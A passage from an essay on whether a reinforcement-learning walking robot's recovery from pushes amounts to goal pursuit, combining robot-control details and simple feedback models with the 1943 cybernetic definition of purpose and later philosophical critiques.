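# Goal pursuit or stabilizing feedback: judging a walking robot that recovers from pushes

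## The walking robot, its controller and the question

Engineers now commonly train the controllers of legged robots by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, gets a numerical reward for them and gradually shifts toward the actions that bring more reward. A robot that has learned to walk this way keeps roughly to the speed its operator sets. If someone shoves it, it staggers, takes a few hurried steps and, often within a second or two, walks on at the commanded speed without anyone steering it through the recovery.

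People who watch the robot recover tend to say that it is trying to keep its speed, though this may be only a figure of speech. A marble in a bowl also comes back after a knock, and hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. But a well-known definition of purpose from 1943 requires little more than negative feedback, and the robot seems to meet it easily. Whether the recovery counts as pursuing a goal depends largely on what happens inside the controller.

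### From sensor readings to joint motors

The robot is controlled by a *policy*, a trained neural network that maps its sensor readings and a command to joint targets many times a second. The *command* is the forward, sideways and turning velocity that an operator or another program tells the robot to keep. *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026), an open-source framework for training robots in simulation, includes a velocity-tracking task with typical inputs: inertial readings such as the body's angular velocity, the direction of gravity relative to the body (which gives the tilt), joint positions and velocities, the policy's last output, and the command.

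Most of the command specifies the body's linear velocity, but only some policies receive the measured or estimated velocity as an input. Spoljaric, Yan and Lee (2025), in *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning*, feed it to the policy of a four-legged robot, as do Olsen, Pettersen and Alexis (2025), in *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning*. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, withhold it from their humanoid's policy because legged robots have no sensor that measures it directly, and estimating it on real hardware requires additional sensing or computation. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion*, also leave it out, and supply linear acceleration, recent motor torques and foot contacts instead. Their simulated quadruped still gets close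 to the commanded speed, so the network must be inferring its speed from the other inputs. Any comparison between actual and commanded speed is therefore implicit in the network's weights, rather than an explicit subtraction of one from the other.

What comes out is a target angle for each joint: twelve of them for a typical quadruped, twenty-nine for the Unitree G1, a humanoid that several of the recent papers use. A simple motor controller then drives each joint toward its target:

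torque = K_p × (target angle − actual angle) − K_d × joint velocity

This acts like a damped spring. With K_p = 50, one of the settings that Spoljaric and colleagues tried, a motionless joint 0.1 radians short of its target gets 5 newton-metres of torque. The policies in *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (Belli, Modugno and colleagues, 2026) and *RecoverFormer* (Liu, 2026) run 50 times a second, so each set of targets lasts 20 milliseconds. Olsen and colleagues run theirs at 60 times a second, on top of motor controllers that update 500 times a second. Some of the resistance to a shove comes from the springy joints and would remain even if the network's output did not change. The quadruped of Dowdy and Chagas Vaz is an exception, because its network outputs torques directly.

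### Reward, pushes and freezing

During training the program scores the robot's motion at every step. The part of the score that concerns speed usually looks like this:

reward = exp(−|v* − v|² / σ)

Here v* is the commanded velocity, v is the actual velocity, and σ sets how fast the reward drops as the difference between them, the *velocity error*, grows. Spoljaric and colleagues use a formula that amounts to σ = 0.25. Perfect tracking then gives a reward of 1, an error of 0.5 m/s gives exp(−1), or 0.37, and an error of 1 m/s gives about 0.02. Values of σ can't always be compared directly across papers, because the formulas differ. Olsen and colleagues divide by σ squared. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz do not square the error, so with the same 0.25 an error of 0.5 m/s gives only 0.14.

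Speed is only one part of the score. Spoljaric and colleagues add up eighteen terms, including penalties for tilting, slipping feet, jerky joints and collisions. The terms don't have to describe a gait. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed that fairly plain rewards and simple inputs were enough to teach a robot to walk without example movements, and that simulating thousands of robots in parallel cut training time to minutes.

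The simulation runs in a loop. In the framework of Zakka and colleagues, each step sends the policy's output to the joints, advances the physics, checks for falls, computes the reward, restarts the robots that have failed, draws new commands where they are due, applies any scheduled push and assembles the next set of inputs. The pushes come at random angles and without warning. Spoljaric and colleagues push each simulated robot every six seconds with a force of 50 to 150 newtons, and end the episode early if the robot tips past 90 degrees or lands on its trunk or hips. A robot that falls therefore loses all the reward it could still have collected. The learning algorithm then adjusts the weights so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected reward. Because engineers drop the critic after training, it can use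 inputs that the robot lacks, such as linear velocity in the set-up of Lee and colleagues.

When training ends, the engineers freeze the weights. The *frozen policy* that runs on the robot computes no reward, does not learn from stumbles, and gives the same joint targets for the same inputs. Those inputs can include recent history. The policy in *RecoverFormer* reads the last 50 observations, which cover one second, so it can respond differently to the same posture depending on how the robot got there.

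### Three things called "the goal"

Robotics papers use the word "goal" freely, and for things that are quite different from each other.

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz use "goal" in the standard reinforcement learning sense, in which the agent's goal is to maximize reward. However, the reward is a formula in the training program, and nothing on the walking robot evaluates it. The formula also rewards behavior that no operator asked for. Their quadruped swings its legs for too long at low speeds, and they think this is probably because the reward includes a bonus for time with the feet in the air.

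Elsewhere "goal" means the command. Zakka and colleagues describe velocity targets as "goal signals", and Montenegro, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Steps*, who train a humanoid to step on chosen spots, call the list of target footholds the goal. A command is an input, and an operator can change it from one second to the next while the reward formula stays as it was. It can also come from another loop outside the policy. To send a velocity-tracking robot to a particular place, Montenegro and colleagues use a separate program that sets the commanded velocity in proportion to the distance still to go, up to a maximum. The place itself never reaches the policy. (Other policies do take a target position as their command.)

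There is also the state that the robot's behaviour actually tends toward, which is not specified in advance and has to be measured by running the robot. This state is usually close to the command, but it can be far from it. In the system of Belli and colleagues, the policy selects from a frozen library of movement patterns learned from human motion, and the experimenters varied how many of the library's eight layers it could use. At a command of 3 m/s, the robot moved at 2.95 m/s with five layers and at 0.07 m/s with two. With one layer, it settled into standing still and fell in only 0.2% of runs, although the task was still to track the commanded velocity.

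So the "goal" in "the robot pursues its goal" can mean a formula that is no longer in use, an input, or a state of the moving body. The marble also has a state of that kind, although such a state seems the most natural candidate for a goal.

### How well current policies recover

*Push recovery* means regaining balance and the commanded velocity after an external shove. In simulation, researchers either apply a force for a fraction of a second or overwrite the body's velocity. Dividing the impulse (force times duration) by the robot's mass gives the change in velocity, which makes the two methods comparable. For example, 300 N applied for 0.1 seconds is an impulse of 30 N·s, enough to change the velocity of a 35 kg humanoid by almost 0.9 m/s.

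| Test (all in simulation) | Disturbance | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoljaric and colleagues: quadruped walking at 0.3 m/s | 50–300 N on the trunk for 0.1 s | No fall, walks on to the end of the 5 s trial | 98.7–100% of pushes under 150 N and 82–90% of all pushes under 300 N, across six policies |
| Lee and colleagues: humanoid with a velocity command | Sudden change of 3 m/s (99 N·s), from four directions | No fall | 5.5%, 14.1%, 73.4% and 91.4% for four training methods |
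| Belli and colleagues: humanoid with a velocity command | 5 m/s lengthwise or 3 m/s sideways, every 5 s | Gets up after a fall and resumes tracking | About 98% of falls; upright again in 1.5 s on average |
| Liu: humanoid standing still | 50–300 N on the torso for 0.1 s | Tilt stays within 45°, stable standing within 10 s | 100% up to 100 N, 85% at 150 N, 79% at 200 N, 68% at 250 and 300 N |

The success rates are hard to compare because they count different things. A quadruped that survived its push but then kept walking at only half the commanded speed would pass the first test. The 98% in the third row is a share of falls, so it does not show how many pushes the robot took without falling. Liu's robot has no commanded velocity to regain. *P-BFM* (2026), a study of a general-purpose humanoid controller, uses the criterion closest to push recovery as defined above. A force of 50 to 200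 newtons acts on the pelvis for 0.2 seconds, and a trial succeeds only if both heading and horizontal velocity are back on track within a deadline of 3 or 5 seconds. The paper warns against reading the result as a general rate of recovery from falls.

The spread in the second row is the most informative result here. Lee and colleagues gave all four policies the same network design, inputs, commands and schedule of training pushes, but different rewards. Practice with pushes evidently does not guarantee recovery from large ones, since the policy trained with the task reward alone fell in 94.5% of trials. The best policy got an extra reward for keeping its momentum and foot forces close to those of precomputed reference motions. However, the researchers tuned the extra reward terms for recovery, which could not benefit the policy trained without them.

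Lee and colleagues report average recovery times from 10.52 seconds for the worst policy to 2.48 seconds for the best, but these averages count every fall as a fixed penalty time. The worst policy nearly always fell, so the penalty must be around 11 seconds. That implies the best policy recovered in roughly 1.7 seconds in the trials where it stayed up. This fits their plot of one sideways push, in which the velocity error drops below 0.2 m/s after 1 to 1.5 seconds. Liu's standing robot takes about as long to stop swaying.

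I would not lean on the exact percentages, and the papers themselves give reasons for that.

Liu's force sweep gives 85% at 150 newtons, while a separate run at the same force under nominal conditions gives 93.5%. Lee and colleagues report that their second-best policy succeeds more than 80% of the time at an impulse of 99 N·s, but they also report 73.4% for that policy at the same impulse. There is even less evidence from hardware. The same group repeatedly pushed a real G1 by hand and it kept walking, but they present this as a demonstration and give no success rate.

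### A one-line model of the recovery

For working through definitions it helps to have something much simpler than a robot with twenty-nine joints. Take a single body that moves along a line:

m · dv/dt = −k(v − v*) + F

Here m is the mass, v the velocity, v* the commanded velocity and F any outside force. The term −k(v − v*) represents the combined effect of the network, the motors and the legs as a force that opposes the velocity error in proportion to its size. If m is 50 kg and k is 100 N·s/m, a shove of 50 N·s adds 1 m/s. The added speed then decays with a time constant of m/k = 0.5 seconds, so it falls to about 37% of its value every half second. A robot walking at a commanded 1 m/s that gets this shove from behind moves at 2 m/s just afterwards, 1.37 m/s after half a second, 1.14 m/s after one second and 1.02 m/s after two.

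This illustration uses round numbers and is not fitted to any robot, and k is not stored as a value in the network. The model also leaves out falling. In it, the effect of a shove ten times as strong would die away just as smoothly, whereas a robot running a real policy falls if it is pushed hard enough.

Even so, the model gives a rough idea of why training with pushes tends to produce recovery. With σ = 0.25, the robot loses about as much tracking reward in the stagger just described as it would earn in half a second of perfect walking. If it falls, it loses all later reward. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, and with Liu's settings (a factor of 0.99 per step, 50 steps a second) all later reward is worth about as much as two seconds of perfect walking. The robot therefore loses at least four times as much reward by falling as by staggering.

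### Reflex, feedback, pursuit, and a planner for comparison

A *reflex* is a response determined by the present stimulus and bodily state, regardless of its effects. A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick whether or not kicking is useful. *Stabilizing feedback* is a process in which a deviation from some state produces a change that reduces the deviation. A response can be both. In the model, the force is reflex-like because the present velocity and the command determine it completely, and it is stabilizing feedback because it always reduces the velocity error.

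The working definition of *goal pursuit* here is behaviour that depends on the outcome it leads to, and so changes when the value of that outcome or the way to reach it changes. For example, someone walking to a shop turns back on hearing that it has closed, and takes another street if the usual one is blocked. Some accounts of goals have weaker requirements. The frozen policy is hard to classify under the working definition because outcomes shaped its responses, but only during training.

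A *planning controller* is a good comparison because its dependence on outcomes is written into its program. While running, it uses a model of the robot to predict where a sequence of future actions would lead, adds up the cost with an explicit cost function, and searches for a sequence with a lower cost. It carries out the beginning of the best sequence it finds, then starts again from the new state. *LocoWM* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the usual version of this, model predictive control, with reactive control, which corrects a deviation only once it shows up in the sensor readings. The paper's own system falls between the two. One frozen network predicts how the robot's tilt and acceleration will develop after a proposed action, and another frozen network corrects the action accordingly. Because the system predicts but does not search through alternatives, it is not a planning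 controller in the sense used here.

In the simplified model, a planner can recover from a shove just as the fixed rule does. Suppose the planner chooses force to minimize q times the squared velocity error plus r times the squared force, added up over all future time. A standard result in control theory gives the best force as −√(q/r) · (v − v*). If q/r is 10,000, this is the fixed rule with k = 100, and the two recovery curves coincide. They differ if someone quadruples r while the robot is walking. The planner's k drops to 50 and its next recovery has a time constant of one second, while the fixed rule doesn't use r, so its time constant stays at half a second.

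## Checking for negative feedback: the 1943 definition of purpose

Until someone changes r, the planner and the fixed rule produce the same recovery, so an observer who only watches the robot can't tell which is running. The best-known definition of purpose puts the two in the same class by design. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed classifying the behaviour of any object, living or not, by how its output relates to its input. Output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input is any outside event that modifies the object. They left the object's materials and inner organization to a separate kind of study.

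The proposal came out of weapons research. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the present state and an intended one. Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist, added the comparison with animals.

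Their classification is a series of divisions, each made within one branch of the division above it:

- Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive otherwise.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and random otherwise.
- Purposeful behaviour is feedback behaviour if signals from the goal modify it while it is under way.
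- Feedback behaviour is predictive if the object acts on where the goal is going to be. Prediction comes in orders, roughly according to how many paths the object has to foresee.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* uses "teleological" for the feedback branch of its classification, and by the end of the paper the word simply means "controlled by negative feedback". The paper acknowledges that its divisions are somewhat arbitrary and that others were possible, such as linear versus non-linear behaviour.

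### Motors, clocks and torpedoes

A thrown stone behaves passively because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird does too, because it steers with energy that stays in the air around it. The walking robot has a battery and motors, but its recovery from a push from behind is poor evidence that it behaves actively. In the simplified velocity model, a push that speeds up a 50 kg robot from 1 to 2 m/s raises its kinetic energy from 25 to 100 joules. To recover, the robot has to get rid of 75 joules, which a passive brake could do. Recovery from a push from the front that stops the robot is better evidence, because the robot then has to supply 25 joules to walk at 1 m/s again, and on level ground only its own motors can supply them.

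The next division is harder. A goal, for Rosenblueth and colleagues, is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. They concede that "may be interpreted" is vague, and they defend the concept by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses the purpose, and the muscle contractions follow without being chosen one by one. (The operator of a walking robot is in a similar position, choosing 1 m/s and not twenty-nine joint angles.)

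Some machines, such as a target-seeking torpedo, are intrinsically purposeful in this sense, but others are not. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement isn't directed toward a specific final condition. A gun can hit a target, but reaching a goal isn't intrinsic to how it performs, because someone can just as well fire it at random.

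A robot walking steadily at 1 m/s resembles the clock because it repeats the same cycle of steps and never reaches an endpoint. If "final" means that the movement ends there, a velocity can't be a final condition, and the robot has no purpose until it receives a command to stop.

That reading is probably too strict. The same paper says that continuous feedback is especially effective when the goal is moving, so maintaining a relation to something seems to be enough. Near its end, the paper also describes teleological behaviour as controlled by the difference between the object's present state and the final state that counts as its purpose. This description mentions no other object, and the velocity error is such a difference.

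Self-correction doesn't distinguish the robot from the clock, because both restore a rate and leave the accumulated error in place. A robot pushed above its commanded speed slows down, but in the simplified model a push that adds 1 m/s leaves it permanently half a metre ahead of where it would have been. Similarly, if someone nudges a clock's pendulum, the swing returns to its usual size within a few minutes, but if someone puts the hands ten minutes ahead, they stay ten minutes ahead. Comparing the clock's hands with the robot's speed would compare a reading with a rate. Whatever separates the robot from the clock therefore has to come from the next division, feedback.

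The other object or event could be the ground, but the command is a better candidate. When the operator lowers the command from 1 to 0.5 m/s, the robot slows down, so its velocity follows an outside event in time. The command still differs from the torpedo's target, because a ship's signal changes as the torpedo approaches, while the joystick sends the same number however fast the robot is going. The error exists only inside the robot, which receives both the command and the sensor readings.

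Engineers have long built machines that hold a quantity steady in this way. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, describes James Watt's governor of 1788, in which two spinning balls swing outward as a steam engine speeds up, closing its steam valve. The book later presents a car's cruise control as a case of purposeful behaviour. The 1943 paper mentions no machine that holds a speed or a temperature, and its purposeful machines all home in on an object. Later readers have readily included such machines. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a doctoral thesis on the history of such accounts, lists thermostats alongside torpedoes as examples of the paper's teleological class.

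### Does the velocity error reach the network?

When a snake strikes at a frog, the strike is over before nerve impulses from the eye could change it. Rosenblueth and colleagues call this purposeful behaviour without feedback. They give a second example, a machine aimed at a lamp even though it cannot sense light. These examples are not quite consistent with their statement that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas suggests that the two positions can be reconciled because a signal from the goal triggers the snake's strike, but the goal continues to modify the movement only in teleological behaviour.

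For a walking robot, then, the error has to keep affecting what the network does. Policies differ a great deal in how it could.

Some policies receive the body's velocity as an input. The network then has both the command and the velocity it needs to compute the error, but it might still ignore one of them. An experimenter can test this in simulation by adding 0.3 m/s to the velocity the network receives. Under a command of 1 m/s, the simplified model then settles at 0.7 m/s, where the error appears to be zero. A real policy has other inputs that indicate its speed, so it may shift by less. If it doesn't shift at all, it isn't using the velocity reading to hold its speed, and any feedback runs through the other inputs.

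Other policies, such as that of Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, lack this input and apparently infer their speed. Staying close to the commanded speed on undisturbed ground doesn't prove that they do, because a network could have learned which gait produces which speed and select the gait without using feedback about its actual speed.

A disturbance can distinguish between the two possibilities if it changes the speed and little else. A push also tilts the body, and a network that responded only to tilt might restore the speed by accident, so it helps to produce the same error in another way. A robot commanded to walk at 1 m/s and pushed to 2 m/s has the same velocity and command as one that was walking at 2 m/s when its operator lowered the command to 1 m/s. If both brake in a similar way, and brake harder when the error is larger, then the error is reaching the network somehow. The 1943 definition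 doesn't require a velocity sensor or an identifiable subtraction in the weights.

A controller that replays a fixed gait sends the same joint targets in the same order whatever happens. None of the recent studies uses such a controller, but it makes a useful comparison. If the gait consists of 0.4 m steps at 2.5 steps per second, the robot covers 1 m every second as long as it stays upright and its feet don't slip. It may well return to 1 m/s after a mild push, because the length and timing of the steps allow no other speed. But the controller sends the same joint targets with or without the push, so the velocity error does not affect its output.

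Checking for negative feedback requires looking inside the robot, although the 1943 method is supposed to ignore the inside of the object. Seen from outside, the replayed gait and the velocity-sensing policy both return to 1 m/s after a mild push. Under stronger pushes, the replayed gait would probably fall sooner because it can't take an extra or longer step, but that would only show that it recovers less well. To see whether the error modifies the behaviour, one has to record the joint targets, which means drawing the boundary of "the object" around the network, whereas the robot counted as active because the boundary included its motors.

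The replayed gait also uses feedback at a lower level, because the motor controllers still correct errors in the joint angles. By the 1943 definition, each knee and ankle is therefore a teleological system whose goal is an angle, even when the robot as a whole does not have a velocity as its goal.

### Corrections that come too late

Rosenblueth and colleagues warn that feedback can make a machine miss its goal. They describe a machine that steers toward a moving light and overshoots when the light moves. The stronger signal from the other side then turns it back, but it overshoots by more each time until it misses the light altogether. In their words, the feedback becomes positive at certain frequencies. They compare this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass to the mouth, until the water spills. Based on this resemblance,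 they tentatively suggest that the cerebellum's main job is to control this kind of feedback.

A delay is enough to produce the effect in the simplified velocity model. Let the force at time t depend on the velocity as it was τ seconds earlier:

m · dv/dt = −k(v(t − τ) − v*) + F

With m = 50 kg and k = 100 N·s/m as before, a push at time zero raises the robot's speed from the commanded 1 m/s to 2 m/s. The table gives its speed afterwards in m/s.

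| Delay τ | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s | 2.5 s | 4.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.37 | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 s | 1.37 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 s | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| 1 s | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 3.04 |

In the third row, one second after the push, the robot with a half-second delay is moving at exactly the commanded speed. But the force is still 100 newtons backwards, because it depends on the reading from half a second earlier, when the robot was 1 m/s too fast. So the robot slows to 0.5 m/s before it recovers. With a one-second delay, each swing is bigger than the one before, and the robot is soon walking backwards.

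How the speed recovers depends on the product of the correction's strength and the delay, (k/m)τ. Up to 1/e, or about 0.37, the speed returns without overshooting. Between that and π/2, about 1.57, it overshoots and settles. Above π/2, the swings grow. With k/m = 2 per second, the limit is a delay of 0.79 seconds. A policy that updates fifty times a second is far below this limit if the update interval is the only delay. Making the correction ten times as strong would lower the limit to about 0.08 seconds, so a controller that corrects velocity errors more strongly needs more recent readings.

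The force on the robot in the last row depends on the velocity error by the same formula, and with the same strength, as in the other rows, but the robot never settles into a final condition. An observer who saw only its output would see no goal. The patient who spills the water does have a purpose, but the observer knows that from having asked the patient to lift the glass. The definition therefore seems to depend more on success than its wording suggests.

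### Stepping where the body will be

An amoeba follows the source it reacts to and shows no sign of extrapolating its path when it moves. A cat runs to where the mouse will be, which Rosenblueth and colleagues call first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, since the thrower must also foresee the stone's path, and shooting with a sling or a bow is of a higher order still. They add that prediction needs information about time as well as space, and that a bloodhound on a trail doesn't predict because it gets information only about distance from a smell.

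Foot placement after a push is the likeliest case of prediction in a walking robot. A common simplification in robotics treats the body as a single mass at a constant height h, balanced on a weightless leg. Once the mass is past the foot, gravity carries it further away, and faster the further it has gone. The *capture point* is the spot where the foot has to stand for the body to come to rest exactly above it:

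capture point = x + v · √(h/g)

Here x is the position of the centre of mass, v its velocity and g the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². For a centre of mass 0.7 m above the ground, √(h/g) is 0.27 seconds. To stop, a body moving at 1 m/s therefore needs a foot 0.27 m in front of its centre of mass, or 0.53 m in front at 2 m/s. If the foot lands nearer than that, the body passes over it and keeps moving, and if it lands further away, the body stops short and tips back. A robot meant to keep walking steps a little short of the capture point.

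But the leg needs time to swing, and the body keeps falling in the meantime. Suppose the centre of mass is right above the supporting foot and moving at 1 m/s, and the other foot lands 0.3 seconds later. At the start, the capture point is 0.27 m ahead of the supporting foot. By touchdown, that distance has roughly tripled to 0.82 m. A robot that aimed for the initial capture point would step about half a metre short.

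By the 1943 standard, a foot that lands in the right place is predictive, just as a cat chasing a mouse is. Policies also receive the kind of information that prediction is supposed to require, such as joint velocities, angular velocity or a short history of readings. One could check a particular policy by pushing the robot with different strengths and seeing whether its footholds follow the capture point's position at touchdown or at lift-off. A robot that survives large pushes in one or two steps almost certainly isn't following the lift-off position.

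This prediction is minimal, though. With the timing fixed as in the example, the forecast amounts to placing the foot 0.82 m ahead for every metre per second of speed. A rule that multiplies the present speed by 0.82 does this without representing any future state. The system of Zhao and colleagues uses a separate network to forecast the robot's tilt before the robot moves, but the definition would give both systems the same label because it depends only on where the foot lands.

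The order of prediction is uncertain too. The body and the foot each follow a path, which suggests second-order prediction, as in throwing a stone at a moving target. But a thrower can't correct a stone after releasing it, while a policy running 50 times a second can redirect the foot fifteen times during a 0.3-second swing. The policy may never need to predict the foot's path, so first-order seems the safer description. Finding out whether a robot would prepare for a push that hasn't happened yet would take a separate test.

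### Taylor's roulette wheel and the car that follows a man

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) examined the 1943 paper term by term. He pointed out that if behaviour is any change of an object relative to its surroundings, then a perfectly static object behaves as soon as other things move around it. A robot standing still in a busy corridor would be behaving. This is only a minor problem for the definition of purpose, since standing still would also have to pass the tests for purpose and feedback.

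Taylor's objection to the word "correlation" is more serious. The paper uses the word once and never defines it, so he took it in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. Almost any end state then qualifies as a goal. Nahas reports two of his examples. A roulette wheel becomes purposeful when somebody fixes a weight to it, because it now comes to rest at a particular place. A clock that breaks down at midnight on the first of January has also reached a final condition correlated with an event. By the same reasoning, a robot whose battery dies beside a lamp post would be purposeful. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

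Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to nearly everything in their paper. In their best-known example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a car follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if it were driven by mechanical sense organs and controls instead of a human being. They insisted that purpose must "be recognizable from the nature of the act" and not from speculation about what is inside.

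They had a point for narrow tasks, where a person and a simple machine can obey the same equation. *Traffic Dynamics*, a study of how drivers follow the car in front, found that a driver's acceleration is proportional to the difference in speed between the two cars about 1.5 seconds earlier, with a constant of about 0.37 per second. This is the delayed velocity model, with the speed of the car in front as the command. The product of the constant and the delay is 0.56, so a single driver should overshoot slightly and settle. In a long line of cars, disturbances grow from car to car when this product is above 0.5, and the study concluded that people drive on the verge of instability. But the equation covers only how drivers follow a car, and nobody would expect it to hold for a driver who sees smoke coming from the engine.

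Nahas reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener also made a concession in their reply by revising their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour. Their examples were a compass needle and the weighted roulette wheel. Under the revised classification, whether the robot has a purpose no longer depends on its motors. If a compass needle has a purpose, it is hard to see how to deny one to a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl.

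The stopped clock and the dead battery still fall outside the teleological class, because no error signal led them to their final states. A velocity-tracking robot meets that condition. The problem with "correlation" does apply to it, since its target is a number and one has to decide whether matching a number is a relation to an object or event. Taylor's doubt about human purposes also applies, but less strongly than it does to most machines, because the robot receives a human purpose as an explicit input, which an observer can read without guessing.

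### Missing goals and too many goals

At the end of the 1950s, the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two further difficulties. One is that the thing an animal or a person is after may not exist. Nahas finds the same worry forty years earlier in the psychologist and philosopher Ralph Perry, who described someone hunting for a pin where there is none. The search is plainly purposeful, but no signals can come from a pin that isn't there, and the searcher will never reach any correlation with it.

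A torpedo launched into an empty sea has this problem, and so does a robot told to follow a person who has left the building. A commanded velocity mostly avoids it, because a target that is a number can affect the robot without existing anywhere in the surroundings. If an operator commands 10 m/s from a robot that can only manage 3, the robot will never reach the commanded speed, but the command is still an input and the velocity error at top speed is still a definite 7 m/s. Defining a goal as a condition that the object actually reaches still fails, because it would make the robot's goal whatever speed it ends up at. The restricted policy of Belli and colleagues, which settled into standing still under a command of 3 m/s, would count as having reached its goal.

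Scheffler's other difficulty is that behaviour usually reaches many conditions at once, and the definition does not say which of them is the goal. A torpedo that hits a ship also reaches the ship's cook. Similarly, when the walking robot returns to 1 m/s, it also returns to a momentum of 50 kg·m/s, a kinetic energy of 25 joules, its usual step rate and the pace of the person walking beside it. The command shows which of these the operator wanted, but not which of them the policy's responses maintain. Experiments can separate some of the candidates. If the robot carries an extra 10 kg and still returns to 1 m/s, its momentum is now 60 kg·m/s, so it was not maintaining momentum. The need for such experiments is a gap in the 1943 account, even when the target is a number.

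### The thermostat and the person

A policy that passes the checks on feedback, whether it senses its speed or infers it, counts as active, purposeful and teleological, with first-order prediction if its feet land where the body is going to be. The replayed gait is still classed with the clock as far as speed is concerned. So by the 1943 definition, a robot that recovers from a push in the ordinary way is pursuing a goal, as are Watt's governor and, if the target may be a number, a thermostat. Calling the recovery stabilizing feedback doesn't change this, because teleology here means only feedback that corrects an error relative to a goal.

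The classification separates a thermostat from a person only by the order of prediction. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that humans may be capable of quite high orders, while the nervous system of a rat or a dog probably stops short of the third or fourth. They also say that studying the internal structure of organisms and machines reveals deep differences, but the ones they list concern construction, such as proteins versus metals and the speed of nerve fibres versus that of circuits. None concerns where a goal comes from or what happens when it stops being worth reaching.

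According to Nahas, the philosopher Hans Jonas described the missing distinction as the difference between serving a purpose and carrying one out. The householder chooses the thermostat's temperature and the operator chooses the robot's velocity, but the person lifting the glass chose to drink. Perry had earlier given a criterion that can be checked in a machine. He thought that talk of means and ends makes sense only where an animal learns by trial and error, because there one tendency determines what counts as success and the animal keeps the actions that led to it. The walking robot comes fairly close to this during training, when the reward determines what counts as success. After the freeze, it still has the actions that the reward selected, but no longer the reward. The 1943 definition applies equally before and after, because the velocity error modifies the robot's steps in both cases.

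## Measuring persistence and plasticity after a push

The 1943 definition requires that a signal of the remaining error guide the correction. Other accounts of goals are based on how reliably the result is achieved. If the robot regained 1 m/s after one particular shove and fell after every other, hardly anyone would say that it was trying to keep its speed. People say it is trying because it regains the speed after shoves of many sizes, from many sides and at any point in its stride.

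Two properties describe this dependability. *Persistence* is the tendency to return to a course toward a state after a disturbance, and *plasticity* is the ability to reach a state from different starting points or by different means. Both seem to come in degrees, and two biologists have proposed formulas for them.

### Three accounts of a dependable result

The Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite gave the simplest account of plasticity in the late 1940s and again in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). He treated behaviour as a chain of events that follows from a system's initial state and the conditions around it. The variancy is his term for the set of all outside conditions under which the chain ends at the goal from a given initial state. Behaviour is plastic if this set has more than one member. For a robot at a given point in its stride, the set contains all the pushes, slopes and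 floor surfaces under which it returns to the commanded speed.

How well a robot recovers can depend on the direction of the push. Spoljaric and colleagues plotted which pushes their simulated quadruped survived, and under every policy it handled pushes along the line of walking better than pushes from the side. It also survived a smaller range of pushes under a policy with stiff joints (K_p = 50) than under one with soft joints (K_p = 20).

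Braithwaite's definition does not specify what the system does to reach the goal. The theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff centred his account on this. In *Analytical Biology* (1950) he defined *directive correlation* as a relation between an earlier event, a circumstance and a response that both result from it, and a later outcome. The response is directively correlated with the circumstance if, across a range of earlier events, each response produces the outcome in the circumstance it meets, and a mismatched response would not.

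Suppose someone shoves a robot sideways while it is walking straight ahead, with a commanded sideways velocity of zero. The shove is the earlier event, the body's sideways speed is the circumstance, the place where the free foot lands is the response, and the end of the sideways motion is the outcome. Take the pendulum model of foot placement again, with the centre of mass 0.7 m high and directly above the supporting foot, and with the free foot landing 0.3 seconds later. Ignoring the normal sway from foot to foot, the free foot has to land 0.16 m to the side to stop a sideways speed of 0.2 m/s, 0.33 m for 0.4 m/s and 0.49 m for 0.6 m/s. A robot that always stepped 0.33 m to the side would stop its sideways motion only after the middle shove. It would tip back after the weakest, and its body would carry on over the foot after the strongest.

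This matching doesn't require feedback during the movement. A robot that chose the foothold at the moment of the push and then swung its leg without further feedback would meet Sommerhoff's criterion, and so would the snake whose strike Rosenblueth and colleagues classified as purposeful but without feedback.

Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* reports the philosopher Ernest Nagel's definitions of plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic if it can reach the goal state by alternative paths or from different initial positions. It is persistent if the system can, within limits, adjust its behaviour to internal or external events that threaten to keep it from the goal. Nagel also required the system's parts to respond to changes in one another in a way that compensates for the deviation. He added a condition about independent variables that was supposed to exclude the marble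 in the bowl.

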